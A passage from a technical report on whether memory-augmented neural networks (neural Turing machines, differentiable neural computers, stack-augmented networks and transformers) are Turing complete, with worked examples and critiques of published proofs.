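$$w^w_t = g^w_t\,\big(g^a_t\,a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\,c^w_t\big).$$

The content weighting $c^w$ works as in the NTM, and so do erasing and adding.

**Links.** A precedence weighting $p$ keeps track of the last row written. A matrix $L$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns records the order of writes, so that $L(i,j)$ is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to row $i$ directly after row $j$:

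$$L_t(i,j) = \big(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\big)\,L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^w_t(i)\,p_{t-1}(j),$$

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)\,p_{t-1} + w^w_t.$$

The diagonal of $L$ stays at 0. If the DNC writes to rows 3, 1 and 4 in turn, then $L(1,3)$ and $L(4,1)$ become 1. Cycles without a write change neither $p$ nor $L$, so they do not break the sequence.

**Reading.** Multiplying the read head's previous weighting by $L$ moves it to the row written next, and multiplying by the transpose $L^\top$ moves it to the row written before. Three numbers that add up to 1, the read modes, choose between moving backward, looking up a key and moving forward:

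$$w^r_t = \pi_b\,L_t^\top w^r_{t-1} + \pi_c\,c^r_t + \pi_f\,L_t\,w^r_{t-1}.$$

In the example, a read head on row 3 would move forward to row 1 and then to row 4.

### With a fixed memory

If the number of rows and the precision are both fixed, NTMs and DNCs are finite automata, because they have only finitely many possible states, even counting the weightings and links. The DNCs in the 2016 experiments had up to 512 rows, and 512 rows need 262,144 links. At 32 bits per link, the number of possible states of the links alone has about 2.5 million digits.

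Chung and Siegelmann conclude that NTMs and DNCs with bounded precision are not Turing complete and can simulate only space-bounded Turing machines. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism of the Neural State Turing Machine*, likewise write that the two designs are not Turing complete "in their current form", because their memory has a fixed size.

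Chung and Siegelmann support the claim that these machines can simulate space-bounded Turing machines by citing their theorem about recurrent networks that store a fixed-length tape in their neurons. A large enough controller could contain such a network, but it would then not need the memory matrix. The theorem therefore does not establish whether an NTM can use its matrix as the tape.

### What "asymptotic" completeness means

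Other publications also call neural Turing machines and differentiable neural computers Turing complete. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) says that both can do anything a standard computer can, given enough time steps and memory. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), Turing completeness often follows for networks with an external memory because they can be seen as a control unit with access to unbounded storage.

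Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Computers* that NTMs and DNCs are Turing complete "in the asymptotic sense", but that a particular NTM or DNC with finite precision cannot be, because its memory has a fixed finite size. By a particular one, they mean an architecture with fixed, learned weights. They call such a network Turing complete if it is universal, meaning that for every Turing machine, some initial memory state makes the network emulate that machine exactly.

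Zhuge and colleagues describe unbounded effective memory, meaning infinitely many possible memory states, as necessary for such a network. It is not sufficient, because even a device that only counts its inputs has infinitely many states.

The two camps agree about any given machine. They differ over which parts of it may grow:

| What may grow | What stays fixed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rows and precision | A finite automaton |
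| The number of rows, chosen before each run | Controller and precision | Turing machines whose tape fits into the chosen number of rows |
| The number of rows, during the run | Controller and precision | All Turing machines, under the conditions below |
| The digits in the controller | The number of rows | All Turing machines, by Siegelmann and Sontag's construction |

The last row applies to every machine with a suitable recurrent controller, and the external memory contributes nothing to it.

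*Neural Computers* proposes machines in which a single learned network replaces the processor, memory and screen of a computer. It sets four requirements: the machine must be Turing complete, a user must be able to install any program through ordinary input, normal use must not change the installed programs, and the machine must have advantages over conventional computers. The prototypes, which are video models that generate successive images of a computer screen, are still far from meeting these requirements. One prototype improved from 4 to 83 per cent on arithmetic problems when the researchers reworded the prompts, which they take as a sign that the model is better at rendering answers than at working them out.

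To prove that the NTM or the DNC is Turing complete, one must let the number of memory rows grow and also show that the addressing equations can operate an unlimited memory. A published proof that they can is hard to find. The two arguments below are this report's own, and they first assume that gates and weightings can be exactly 0 or 1.

### An NTM as a tape head

If $g$ is 0, the weighting is one-hot, and one of the three shift strengths is 1, the head moves by exactly one row or stays where it is. Sharpening then has no effect, since powers of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. Each row can hold one tape symbol as a one-hot vector. The controller can be a network of threshold neurons, as in Minsky's construction, that stores the Turing machine's state and transition table.

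A Turing machine writes and then moves, whereas an NTM moves its heads before it uses them, so the write head has to stay one move behind the read head. In each cycle, the controller receives the symbol that the read head found in the previous cycle and looks up the transition. The write head repeats the read head's last move, which takes it to that symbol's row, and replaces the symbol. The read head makes the new move and reads the next symbol.

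Take the tape a b c d. The read head has just moved right to row 3 and read c, and the write head is on row 2. If the machine first writes x and moves left, and then writes y and moves right, the next two cycles are:

| Symbol received | Write head | Read head | Rows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Moves right to row 3, writes x | Moves left to row 2, reads b | a b x d |
| b | Moves left to row 2, writes y | Moves right to row 3, reads x | a y x d |

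The heads are always on different rows when they act, so it makes no difference which acts first. Each step of the Turing machine takes one cycle.

For a bounded tape, this supplies the missing step in the claim about space-bounded machines. For an unbounded tape, the program that runs the NTM has to add more rows. The tape only needs to be unbounded on the right. Because a head can move by only one row per cycle, the program can add one blank row at the end in every cycle, and the head will never catch up with the end of the memory. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, note that the number of rows need not be fixed, and nothing in the controller depends on it.

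The result is a single finite description that works for inputs of every length, and every stored number is 0 or 1. An NTM whose controller contains the table of a universal Turing machine can run every program. However, a computer following the equations literally would update every row in every cycle, which takes on the order of $T^2$ row updates for $T$ steps.

The NTM also has to keep running after its input ends. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) says that designs of this kind usually need both conditions, the same module applied in a loop and access to unbounded memory.

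The argument depends on the controller receiving what the heads read. Faria and Candido Junior built a faster version, the P-NTM, in which the head moves depend only on the current input. A single P-NTM layer therefore cannot choose its next move based on the symbol under its head. The same obstacle keeps linear fast-weight networks from being Turing complete in one pass. In their experiments, the model generated its answers one symbol at a time and took each symbol as its next input, which can make later head moves depend on what the heads read earlier.

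### A DNC as a queue

A DNC has no shift, so it cannot move along its rows in the same way. Following the links would not work either, because when a DNC rewrites a row, it deletes the row's links to the rows before and after it. The machine could then no longer use the links to move between that tape cell and its neighbours.

The links do work for a queue, a list in which items join at the back and leave from the front. Writing to a fresh row adds an item at the back, and reading forward returns the items in the order they arrived.

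A finite control with one queue is Turing complete, because it can pass the whole tape through the queue once for every step of the Turing machine. The queue holds the tape from left to right, with a mark on the symbol under the head. The control keeps one more symbol in hand, which at the start of each round is the end marker #. It repeatedly removes the front symbol, appends the one in hand and keeps the new one, with changes near the mark. Suppose that the tape is a b c d with the head on c, and the machine writes x and moves left:

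| Removed | Appended | Queue afterwards, front first | In hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | a b (c) d | # |
| a | # | b (c) d # | a |
| b | a | (c) d # a | b |
| (c) | (b) | d # a (b) | x |
| d | x | # a (b) x | d |
| # | d | a (b) x d | # |

The control needs to hold the symbol because a left move marks a symbol that has already left the queue. For a right move, the control marks the next symbol. If the next symbol is #, the head has reached the end of the written tape, and the control extends the tape by appending a marked blank.

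Two details of the DNC complicate the procedure. None of its read modes keeps the read head in place. And if the DNC frees a row and writes in the same cycle, it may write to the very row it has just freed. That would delete the link from this row to the next one before the read head had followed it, and the head would lose its place. Spreading each removal over three cycles avoids both problems:

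| Cycle | Free gate | Write head | Read head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frees the row just read | Writes nothing | Moves forward and reads the new front symbol |
| 2 | Off | Appends the symbol in hand | Moves forward again |
| 3 | Off | Appends an extra symbol if the tape has to grow | Moves back to the front symbol |

The DNC can start with a memory of one row, so that looking up any key puts the read head on that row with a weight of exactly 1. The read head can then step forward and back while the rest of the input arrives.

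Graves and colleagues, who designed the DNC, suggest adding memory rows automatically whenever the minimum usage across all rows passes a threshold, meaning that even the least used row is no longer free. They also trained DNCs with one memory size and then ran them with a larger one, without retraining. With the rule for adding rows and the three-cycle procedure, the memory never needs more than a few rows beyond the length of the tape.

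The DNC simulates a Turing machine much more slowly than the NTM does. For a tape of $s$ cells, each step of the Turing machine takes the DNC $s + 1$ removals and therefore at least $3(s+1)$ cycles. With 1,000 cells, that is at least 3,003 cycles, compared with one for the NTM.

### Gates that never reach 0 or 1

In the published equations, the gates are outputs of sigmoid functions, and the shift strengths and read modes come from a softmax. In exact arithmetic, none of these can equal 0 or 1, so both arguments rely on values that the equations do not allow.

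The error in the position of an NTM's head is harmless if the controller sharpens enough. Graves and colleagues (2014) give the example of a head meant to stay in place, with shift strengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Without sharpening, 29 per cent of its weight is on the right row after ten cycles. With $\gamma = 2$, this weight settles at about 96 per cent, because each sharpening removes as much blur as each shift adds.

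The contents of the memory have no such protection. In this example, each neighbouring row has a weight of about 0.02, so every write erases about 2 per cent of that row's contents. After a hundred writes to the same row, the rows next to it retain only about 13 per cent of their original contents. The controller could restore a faded symbol by reading it and writing it again, but a Turing machine may go any length of time without returning to a cell. For a proof, the controller would have to sweep through the memory regularly to refresh it, and the damage between sweeps would have to be bounded.

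In the DNC's queue, by contrast, the contents stay clean because the controller reads every symbol and writes a fresh copy in every round. The position of the read head deteriorates, because a DNC has no sharpening. If everything is exact except for a write gate of 0.99, each link is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and after a hundred moves forward only 13 per cent of the weight is on the right row. Most of the rest is lost, since a DNC's weightings may add up to less than 1.

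On an actual computer, however, rounding can remove these errors completely. With 32-bit numbers, the logistic sigmoid returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 17 and exactly 0 for inputs below about −104. A softmax returns exactly 0 for entries more than about 104 below the largest. A controller with large enough fixed weights can always produce such inputs, which makes every gate and every weighting entry in the two constructions exactly 0 or 1. Rounding would corrupt a long stack code, but it does not harm a one-hot weighting because the entries are only 0 and 1.

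Rounding can also cause failures if a weighting is blurred. If a head spreads evenly over 1,000 rows and $\gamma$ is 16, sharpening raises each weight to the 16th power, which gives $10^{-48}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to 0, and the next operation divides 0 by 0. Faria and Candido Junior avoid the problem by calculating with logarithms.

This settles the question for hand-built machines that run on ordinary hardware with a growing memory. Exact real arithmetic with the original functions still requires a proof that controls the errors. One could instead replace the S-shaped functions with the saturated-linear function, which does reach 0 and 1, but this changes the architecture slightly.

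### Finding rows in a growing memory

Neither construction uses content addressing, apart from the DNC's first lookup. Content addressing does not scale to an unlimited memory with rows of fixed width. A row of $W$ numbers with $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Wb}$ different contents, so a memory with more than $2^{Wb}$ rows must contain identical rows, which no key can distinguish.

If all rows start out the same, content addressing alone cannot use them separately. It gives equal rows equal weights, so every write changes them equally, and the matrix stores no more than a single row could. The NTM avoids this problem with its shift and starting position, and the DNC avoids it by putting the free rows in some order.

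Graves and colleagues argued in 2014 that content addressing is strictly more general than addressing by location, because a row can contain its own location. This is true for any given memory size, but numbering $N$ rows takes $\log_2 N$ bits in every row, so the rows must get wider as the number of rows grows.

The key strength would also have to grow. Cosine similarity is always between −1 and 1, so the best match can have at most $e^{2\beta}$ times the weight of any other row. With $\beta = 5$, this factor is about 22,000, so in a memory with more rows than that, even a perfect match gets less than half of the total weight, however different the other rows are.

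The DNC's links avoid these limits but take up a lot of space. A memory with a million rows has a link matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at 32 bits each. Graves and colleagues describe an approximation that keeps only the largest few links of each row. It needs storage proportional to $N$ and time proportional to $N \log N$ per cycle, and keeping eight links per row made no noticeable difference in their experiments. For the queue it would be exact, since every row has at most one link in each direction. But a program that stores only these links must also store the number of the row each one leads to, which takes 20 bits per link for a million rows and grows with the logarithm of $N$. The full matrix needs only a 0 or 1 in each entry, because the position of the 1 identifies the row.

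## Stacks and tapes that grow during the computation

Stacks are simpler than the addressable memory of an NTM or a DNC, and there are published proofs that networks with growing stacks can be Turing complete. Chung and Siegelmann proved this for a recurrent network with two growing stacks and a fixed number of fixed-precision neurons. In their 40-neuron network, one neuron stores an entire half of the tape as a fraction that gets longer as the tape grows. In the network with stacks, that neuron stores only the few symbols nearest the head, and a stack stores the rest in fixed-length blocks.

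### The growing memory module

A growing memory module is a stack whose items are neurons. The network controls it through two of its own neurons, a push neuron $u$ and a pop neuron $o$, which normally shows the value on top of the stack. After each update of the network, the module follows three rules:

- If $u$ is above 0, the module puts a new neuron with that value on top of the stack and resets $u$ to 0.
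- If $o$ is 0 and the stack is not empty, the module removes the top neuron and sets $o$ to the value of the next one.
- If $o$ is 0 and the stack is empty, the module sets $o$ to a default value.

The network pops a block by setting $o$ to 0. This signal is unambiguous because every symbol, including the blank, has an odd digit, so no stored block has the value 0. The default value is the code for a block of blanks, which the head needs when it moves past the written part of the tape.

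The definition does not include a change to $o$ after a push, but the proof requires $o$ to show the new top block. Chung and Siegelmann's second description of the module supplies this change by treating $u$ and $o$ as pointers into a row of neurons, with $u$ at the first empty neuron and $o$ at the last full one.

### A tape in blocks of three

Chung and Siegelmann give an example with the tape symbols 1, 3, 5 and 7, which also serve as digits in base 8. Each neuron can hold $p = 3$ symbols. The left half of the tape, starting at the head, is 3 5 7 3 5 5 3 7. The network divides it into blocks of three from the far end, which leaves 3 5 for the tape neuron, with the value 3/8 + 5/64 = 29/64. The module holds 7 3 5 as 477/512 and, underneath, 5 3 7 as 351/512.

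The tape neuron must always hold at least one symbol and at most $p$. If a move would empty it, the network pops a block. If a move would give it $p + 1$ symbols, the network pushes the $p$ symbols farthest from the head. Three further machine steps show both cases:

| Machine step | Tape neuron | Module, top block first | Symbols in the tape neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 5 | 7 3 5, then 5 3 7 | 2 |
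| Write 7, move left | 5 | 7 3 5, then 5 3 7 | 1 |
| Write 3, move left | 7 3 5 | 5 3 7 | 3 |
| Write 5, move right | 3 | 5 3 5, then 5 3 7 | 1 |

In the last step, the machine replaces the 7 with a 5 and moves the 3 from the right half to the left half. The network now has 3 5 3 5, so it pushes 5 3 5 and keeps the 3. For one update, a temporary neuron holds all four symbols, one digit more than the theorem allows. The result still holds because the number of digits is still fixed.

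Most stored neurons do nothing for long periods. The $k$th neuron from the top cannot change for at least $(k-1)p + 1$ machine steps, so the work per step does not grow with the tape. Chung and Siegelmann give the bound as $kp$, but the top block in the example leaves the stack after two steps, not three.

### Counting with guard neurons

The network uses a guard neuron $g$ for each half of the tape to determine when to push and pop. The value of $g$ is the number of symbols in the tape neuron divided by $p + 1$, so with $p = 3$ it is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4.

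Two helper neurons, $g'$ and $g''$, detect when the number leaves the allowed range. Let $d_R$ be 1 if the head moves right and $d_L$ be 1 if it moves left. In the second of the three updates for each machine step, the neurons for the left half compute these new values from the old $g$:

$$g \to \sigma\Big(g + \frac{d_R - d_L}{p+1}\Big), \qquad g' \to \sigma\big((p+1)g + d_R - p\big), \qquad g'' \to \sigma\big(2 - (p+1)g - d_R\big).$$

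In the third update, the guard neuron corrects itself:

$$g \to \sigma\Big(g + \frac{p\,(g'' - g')}{p+1}\Big).$$

For $p = 3$, this gives:

| Symbols and move | Old $g$ | $g$ after the second update | Active helper | $g$ after the third update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 1/2 | 1/4 | None | 1/4 |
| 1, left | 1/4 | 0 | $g''$ | 3/4 |
| 3, right | 3/4 | 1 | $g'$ | 1/4 |

Meanwhile, buffer neurons prepare the block to be moved, as Chung and Siegelmann explain in their supplement. For a pop, a buffer neuron copies the top block from the pop neuron. In the third update, the tape neuron receives this block and the pop neuron subtracts it from its own value, which leaves 0 and makes the module pop.

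For a push, a different buffer neuron holds the outgoing block. The push neuron receives this block, and the tape neuron subtracts the same block shifted by one place. In the example, subtracting 0.0535 from the base-8 fraction 0.3535 leaves 0.3, which encodes the single symbol that stays.

### The 54-neuron network

For every Turing machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Gamma|$ symbols, Chung and Siegelmann prove that a network with two growing memory modules and

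$$2|\Gamma| + \lceil \log_2 |Q| \rceil + |Q||\Gamma| + 19$$

neurons simulates each machine step in three updates. The precision can be any fixed $p$ of at least 2. Compared with the network that stores the whole tape in activations, this one has 14 more neurons: six guard neurons and their helpers, four buffer neurons, and four push and pop neurons. For the universal machine with six states and four symbols, the formula gives 8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54.

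64-bit floating-point numbers suit this design well if $p$ is 15. A block then takes 45 bits, and the sixteenth symbol in the temporary neuron takes three more, which is within the 53 bits of precision available. The guard neurons count in sixteenths, which binary arithmetic can represent exactly. A tape of a million symbols takes about 67,000 stored neurons.

Like the 40-neuron network, this one can take on the order of $T^6$ updates to simulate $T$ steps of another machine, so simulating 1,000 steps could take around $10^{18}$ updates. The slowdown comes from the universal machine, which has only 24 combinations of state and symbol and simulates other machines indirectly. A network built directly for a particular machine needs only $3T$ updates.

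A larger universal machine solves most of the problem. In 1966, Frederick Hennie and Richard Stearns described one with several tapes that simulates $T$ steps in time proportional to $T \log T$. For 1,000 steps, that is around 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. Chung and Siegelmann conclude that a network of fixed-precision neurons can match this speed. They state this for a network that gains ordinary neurons as it runs, but two modules per tape would also work. They do not calculate the number of neurons, which would be larger because the network must recognise every combination of a state and one symbol per tape.

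### Other stack-augmented networks

Chung and Siegelmann argue that their proof also covers earlier networks with stacks, because those stacks can simulate a growing memory module. Two well-known designs date from 2015. In the neural stack of Edward Grefenstette and colleagues, the controller supplies a value to push, a push strength and a pop strength, with both strengths between 0 and 1. In the stack of Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov, the controller gives probabilities for pushing, popping and doing nothing, and the new stack is the average of the three outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

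If all strengths and probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, both designs are ordinary stacks. A neural stack imitates a module if it pushes the value $u$ with strength 1 whenever $u$ is above 0 and pops with strength 1 whenever $o$ is 0. (Chung and Siegelmann write that it should pop when $o$ is 1, which contradicts their definition.) Saturated-linear neurons can compute these strengths exactly. The code of a block is at least $1/(2|\Gamma|)$, so $\sigma(2|\Gamma|u)$ gives the push strength and $\sigma(1 - 2|\Gamma|o)$ gives the pop strength. In Joulin and Mikolov's design, the same two numbers are the probabilities of pushing and popping.

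The argument requires two stacks. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) describes a single exact stack of the 2015 kind as enough only for deterministic context-free languages, the languages that a deterministic machine with one stack can recognise. Grefenstette and colleagues also built a queue and a double-ended queue, and either can make a network Turing complete if it is exact and can grow.

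*Transcript-Managed Transformers* also points out that Chung and Siegelmann's theorem covers exact pushes and pops, not the fractional ones that trained networks use. Chung and Siegelmann leave the training of their modules to future work. Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing push directly, so differentiable stacks allow partial operations. Researchers have attached these stacks to many kinds of network. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), for example, combines them with simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers.

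### How partial operations blur a stack

In *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) show how small errors can ruin a differentiable stack. Their example is a design from the 1990s in which each item has an amount between 0 and 1, and a read covers a total amount of 1 from the top. After the network pushes 0.8 of a and then 0.9 of b, it reads 0.9 b + 0.1 a. If it then pops 0.3, it reads 0.6 b + 0.4 a.

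Now suppose that the network repeatedly pushes an a with strength 0.98 and pops it with strength 0.97. Each pair of operations leaves 0.01 of an a on the stack. After 100 pairs, the network reads a full a from the top of the stack, although it has popped as often as it has pushed.

According to Stogin and colleagues, the neural stack of Grefenstette and colleagues has a similar weakness. Joulin and Mikolov round the operations to whole pushes and pops when they test their network. Drift may also contribute to the errors that trained networks make on long inputs. When Mali and colleagues tested a stack-augmented network on nested brackets, it classified 98.5 per cent of strings of up to 120 symbols correctly, but only 49 per cent of strings of 500 to 1,000 symbols. An LSTM without a stack also did much worse on the longer strings, so drift is not the only possible cause.

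### A stack that corrects itself

Stogin and colleagues solve the problem by restoring every cell after every operation. Each cell $K_i$ is a list with one number per symbol. Ideally, the number for the stored symbol is 1 and the others are 0, and an empty cell contains only 0s. The top cell is $K_0$. With a push strength $p_+$ and a pop strength $p_-$, the new contents are

$$K_i \to h\big(p_+ K_{i-1} + p_- K_{i+1} + (1 - p_+ - p_-)K_i\big), \qquad h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x - 1/2)}}.$$

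For the top cell, the symbol to be pushed replaces $K_{i-1}$. The function $h$ applies to each number separately and moves values above 1/2 towards 1 and values below 1/2 towards 0. The constant $H$ determines how steep $h$ is.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that every number in the stack, both strengths and the symbol to be pushed are within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values.
2. The weighted sum is then within $7\varepsilon$ of its ideal value. The push and pop terms contribute at most $2\varepsilon$ each, and the remaining term at most $3\varepsilon$.
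3. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/14, the sum is still on the correct side of 1/2. A large enough $H$ therefore brings the result back to within $\varepsilon$.

The next operation starts with errors no larger than those before, so the errors never exceed $\varepsilon$, however long the computation lasts. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the sum can be wrong by 0.35, and $H = 20$ reduces this to less than 0.05. With the same $H$, a push of 0.98 and a pop of 0.97 leave about 0.00008 of the symbol in the top cell, and repeating the two operations does not increase this amount.

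Stogin and colleagues apply the same function to the neurons that hold the machine's state, and prove that the state and the stack always stay within $\varepsilon$ of those of an exact machine. The required $H$ depends on the machine but not on the length of the input. The function also corrects sufficiently small rounding errors, so a fixed number of digits is enough. It cannot restore a long stack code stored in a single neuron.

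Self-correction takes extra memory and time. The stack gains a cell whenever $p_+$ is above 0, and the logistic function never returns exactly 0, so in exact arithmetic the stack grows at practically every step, even when the machine pops. After $T$ steps it has about $T$ cells. The network updates every cell at each step, which adds up to on the order of $T^2$ cell updates. A program could limit the growth by deleting cells at the bottom whose numbers are all close to 0. In Chung and Siegelmann's module, by contrast, only the top of the stack changes.

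### Seven neurons

Stogin and colleagues use two of these stacks as a tape to build what they call a neural network Turing machine. By their count, their network for the universal machine with six states and four symbols uses seven neurons, six for the states and one for the output. The journal version is *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine with finite precision and time* (Stogin, Mali and Giles, 2024).

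The neuron counts of seven and 54 are not directly comparable, because this network multiplies neuron values, whereas Chung and Siegelmann's only adds them. The product of a state neuron's value and a number from the top cell is close to 1 only if the machine is in that state and scanning that symbol. The 54-neuron network uses 23 neurons to detect these combinations of state and symbol. The count of seven also leaves out the push and pop strengths and the symbol to be written, which the network calculates at every step.

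The network also cannot write a symbol and move left in one step, as an ordinary Turing machine can. It can only write and move right, move left without writing, or do nothing. It could write and move right, then move left twice, but it would need extra states to remember the remaining moves, which could raise the number of states from six to as many as 18. A simpler fix is to change the formula for left moves so that the written symbol replaces the old one as it shifts down the stack. Six state neurons would then be enough.

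Stogin and colleagues say that their network simulates $t$ steps of any Turing machine in time proportional to $t^2$, compared with $t^6$ for the 54-neuron network. Both networks run the same universal machine with a fixed number of updates per step, so their running times can differ only by a constant factor, and one of the figures must be wrong. Mali and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later used $t^6$ for the universal machine.

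### The tensor-based version

That later paper, from 2023, describes the tape, head and control with a single array that has an entry for every combination of cell, symbol, state and head position. Mali and colleagues state that 13 neurons of bounded precision are enough for a universal machine in this design. They also give a six-neuron version. They call it bounded in their conclusion, but the result assumes unbounded precision.

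By the counting argument, 13 neurons of fixed precision cannot contain an unbounded tape, so the tape has to be in the array, which the neuron count excludes. For 1,000 cells, four symbols and seven states, including an added halting state, the array has 1,000 × 4 × 7 × 1,000 = 28 million entries. The connections that turn one configuration into the next form an even larger array, which must also grow with the tape. The neuron count is therefore a poor measure of the system's size, although a finite description is still possible because nearly all of these connections follow the same rule at every cell.

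Mali and colleagues also propose a version with 12 neurons and no recurrent connections, whose weights form an array with 25 indices. One pass through this network takes a fixed amount of time, but a Turing machine may run for any number of steps, so something outside the network would have to apply it repeatedly.

### Where the new cells come from

In all of these constructions, a mechanism outside the network supplies the memory. Chung and Siegelmann include the rules for adding and removing neurons in the definition of their module, and the network's weighted sums do not carry them out. Stogin and colleagues likewise define a stack that grows by one cell when needed, but do not describe a neural circuit that creates the cell.

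Chung and Siegelmann show what happens without this mechanism. A network that contains its own stacks can simulate a machine with a tape of $F$ cells, using

$$2|\Gamma| + \lceil \log_2 |Q| \rceil + |Q||\Gamma| + 10\lceil F/p \rceil + 11$$

neurons. Each block of $p$ cells takes ten neurons, five for each half of the tape, because the head may be at either end and one half may then have to hold everything. For the universal machine, a million cells and $p = 15$, this makes 666,716 neurons, all of which the network updates at every step. To make the tape unbounded, a program would have to add another ten neurons whenever the head reached the end of the memory.

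The theorems hold despite this dependence on an outside supply, because the new cells are blank and all follow the same rule. This makes them equivalent to the blank cells of a Turing machine's tape.

Chung and Siegelmann compare their module to neurogenesis, the birth of new neurons in the adult brain. This process occurs in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in forming memories, and adult mice produce new neurons faster when they have more varied experiences. These findings support the general idea of a memory that recruits neurons, but they give much weaker support to the module itself, which must add a neuron within a single computation step and later return the stored blocks in exact reverse order.

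## Transformers that use their own text or an outside store as tape

Language models also gain memory as they run. They generate text one token (a word, part of a word or a single symbol) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. The growing text can therefore serve as a tape, although the model can only add to it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Several proofs show that transformers are Turing complete if the text can grow without limit, but most of these proofs also require something else to grow.

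### Attention and repeated generation

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer's attention step, every position scores other positions by comparing its query with their keys, then takes an average of their values weighted according to the scores. Softmax gives each of these positions a positive weight. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or divides it equally if there is a tie. Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers usually add a positional encoding, which depends on each token's position. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.

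One pass through a fixed transformer is not Turing complete, because the number of layers is fixed and the amount of work depends only on the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put a single pass inside TC⁰, the class of fixed-depth threshold circuits that also limits S4 and Mamba. Repeated generation removes this limit, because each new token takes another pass and the model can write any number of intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, before it answers.

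### A transformer that looks up what it wrote

Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (journal version 2021) how to build a transformer that simulates any given Turing machine. The transformer's encoder reads the input, and its decoder generates one vector for each step of the machine. Each vector records only the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the direction of the last move.

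The tape itself is not stored anywhere. To find the symbol in a cell, the transformer looks up what the machine last wrote there. Suppose it has generated the vectors for times 0 to $r$. It produces the next one as follows:

1. The first decoder layer applies the machine's transition table to every recorded state and symbol. This gives the next state, the symbol written and the move, with −1 for left and 1 for right.
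2. The second layer pays equal attention to all positions, which averages the moves. If $c_j$ is the number of the cell under the head at time $j$, and the head starts at cell 0, the average is $c_{r+1}/(r+1)$.
3. The third layer searches for the last time the head was on cell $c_{r+1}$ and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then.
4. The decoder outputs the new state, the new symbol and the last move.

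At the beginning, the machine moves through its input from left to right, and the decoder copies the input symbols from the encoder.

For the search in the third layer, the query and keys give each earlier time $j$ the value

$$d_j = \frac{1}{(r+1)(j+1)}\left(c_{r+1} - c_j + \frac{1}{3(r+1)(j+1)}\right),$$

and hard attention selects the time for which $d_j$ is closest to 0. If the head was on a different cell at time $j$, the difference $c_{r+1} - c_j$ is at least 1 in size. If it was on the same cell, only the small last term remains, and that term is smallest for the most recent visit. Here is an example with $r = 4$:

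| Time $j$ | Cell $c_j$ | Symbol written | Move | $d_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | Right | 0.2133 |
| 1 | 1 | b | Right | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 2 | c | Left | −0.0652 |
| 3 | 1 | x | Left | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0 | y | Right | 0.0405 |

The moves add up to 1, so the head is on cell 1 at time 5. It was there at times 1 and 3, and attention selects time 3, so the machine reads x.

If the head has never been on the new cell, attention selects the latest time, $r$. This can't be a real match, because the machine in the proof moves its head at every step. The decoder therefore treats the cell as new and supplies a blank.

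### What the proof assumes

The proof requires rational numbers of unbounded precision and hard attention instead of the softmax used in standard transformers. It also requires a positional encoding that contains $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ for position $i$, instead of the sines and cosines of the original design. The construction scores keys by the absolute value of a dot product and uses feed-forward networks with more layers than usual.

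The required precision grows much more slowly than it does for a stack stored in a neuron. After a million steps, the denominators in $d_j$ can reach about $3 \times 10^{24}$, which takes 82 bits. The 40-neuron network needs about three million bits to store a tape of a million cells. Bates lists the precision needed for the proof as proportional to $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of machine steps.

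But the precision cannot stay fixed in this design, because the positional encoding would then take only finitely many values, which has the same effect as a larger alphabet. Pérez and colleagues show that without positional information, their transformer gives the same answer for any two inputs with the same proportions of symbols. It cannot distinguish a from aa, so it cannot check whether the number of a's is even. It can still check whether a string has more a's than b's, which no finite automaton can do.

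### The Neural GPU

Pérez and colleagues also proved that the Neural GPU is Turing complete. Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever designed this network to learn algorithms. It repeatedly recomputes each cell in a grid from its neighbours by the same rule.

Earlier papers had argued that the Neural GPU is Turing complete by comparing it to cellular automata, which are Turing complete if they have unlimited cells. But the number of cells in a Neural GPU depends on the length of the input. Adding dummy symbols to the input gives it more cells, but nobody can know in advance how many a computation will need. Pérez and colleagues instead use the cells to run a recurrent network like Siegelmann and Sontag's, which stores the tape in the digits of its activations, so the number of cells never has to grow.

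Their proof requires the grid to have edges. If its ends join to form a ring, the network cannot distinguish repeating inputs of different lengths, so it cannot check whether such an input has an even number of symbols.

### Proofs with weaker assumptions

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) proved Turing completeness for decoder-only transformers, the usual design of language models, with explicitly logarithmic precision. The model writes one token per machine step. It compares cell numbers calculated at different positions by using layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers already contain. Rescaling $c/i$ and $1/i$ together to a fixed length gives a result that depends only on the cell number $c$, not on the position $i$. If these transformers write a polynomial number of tokens, they can solve exactly the problems in P.

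Another approach is to keep the precision fixed and make the vectors longer. In 2021, Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma wrote cell numbers and times in binary, with one vector entry per bit. Their decoder finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, using one layer for each bit of the time. Bates's compiled version uses seven such layers for a maximum of 100 steps. Longer running times require more layers and longer vectors, so each network works only up to a certain number of steps.

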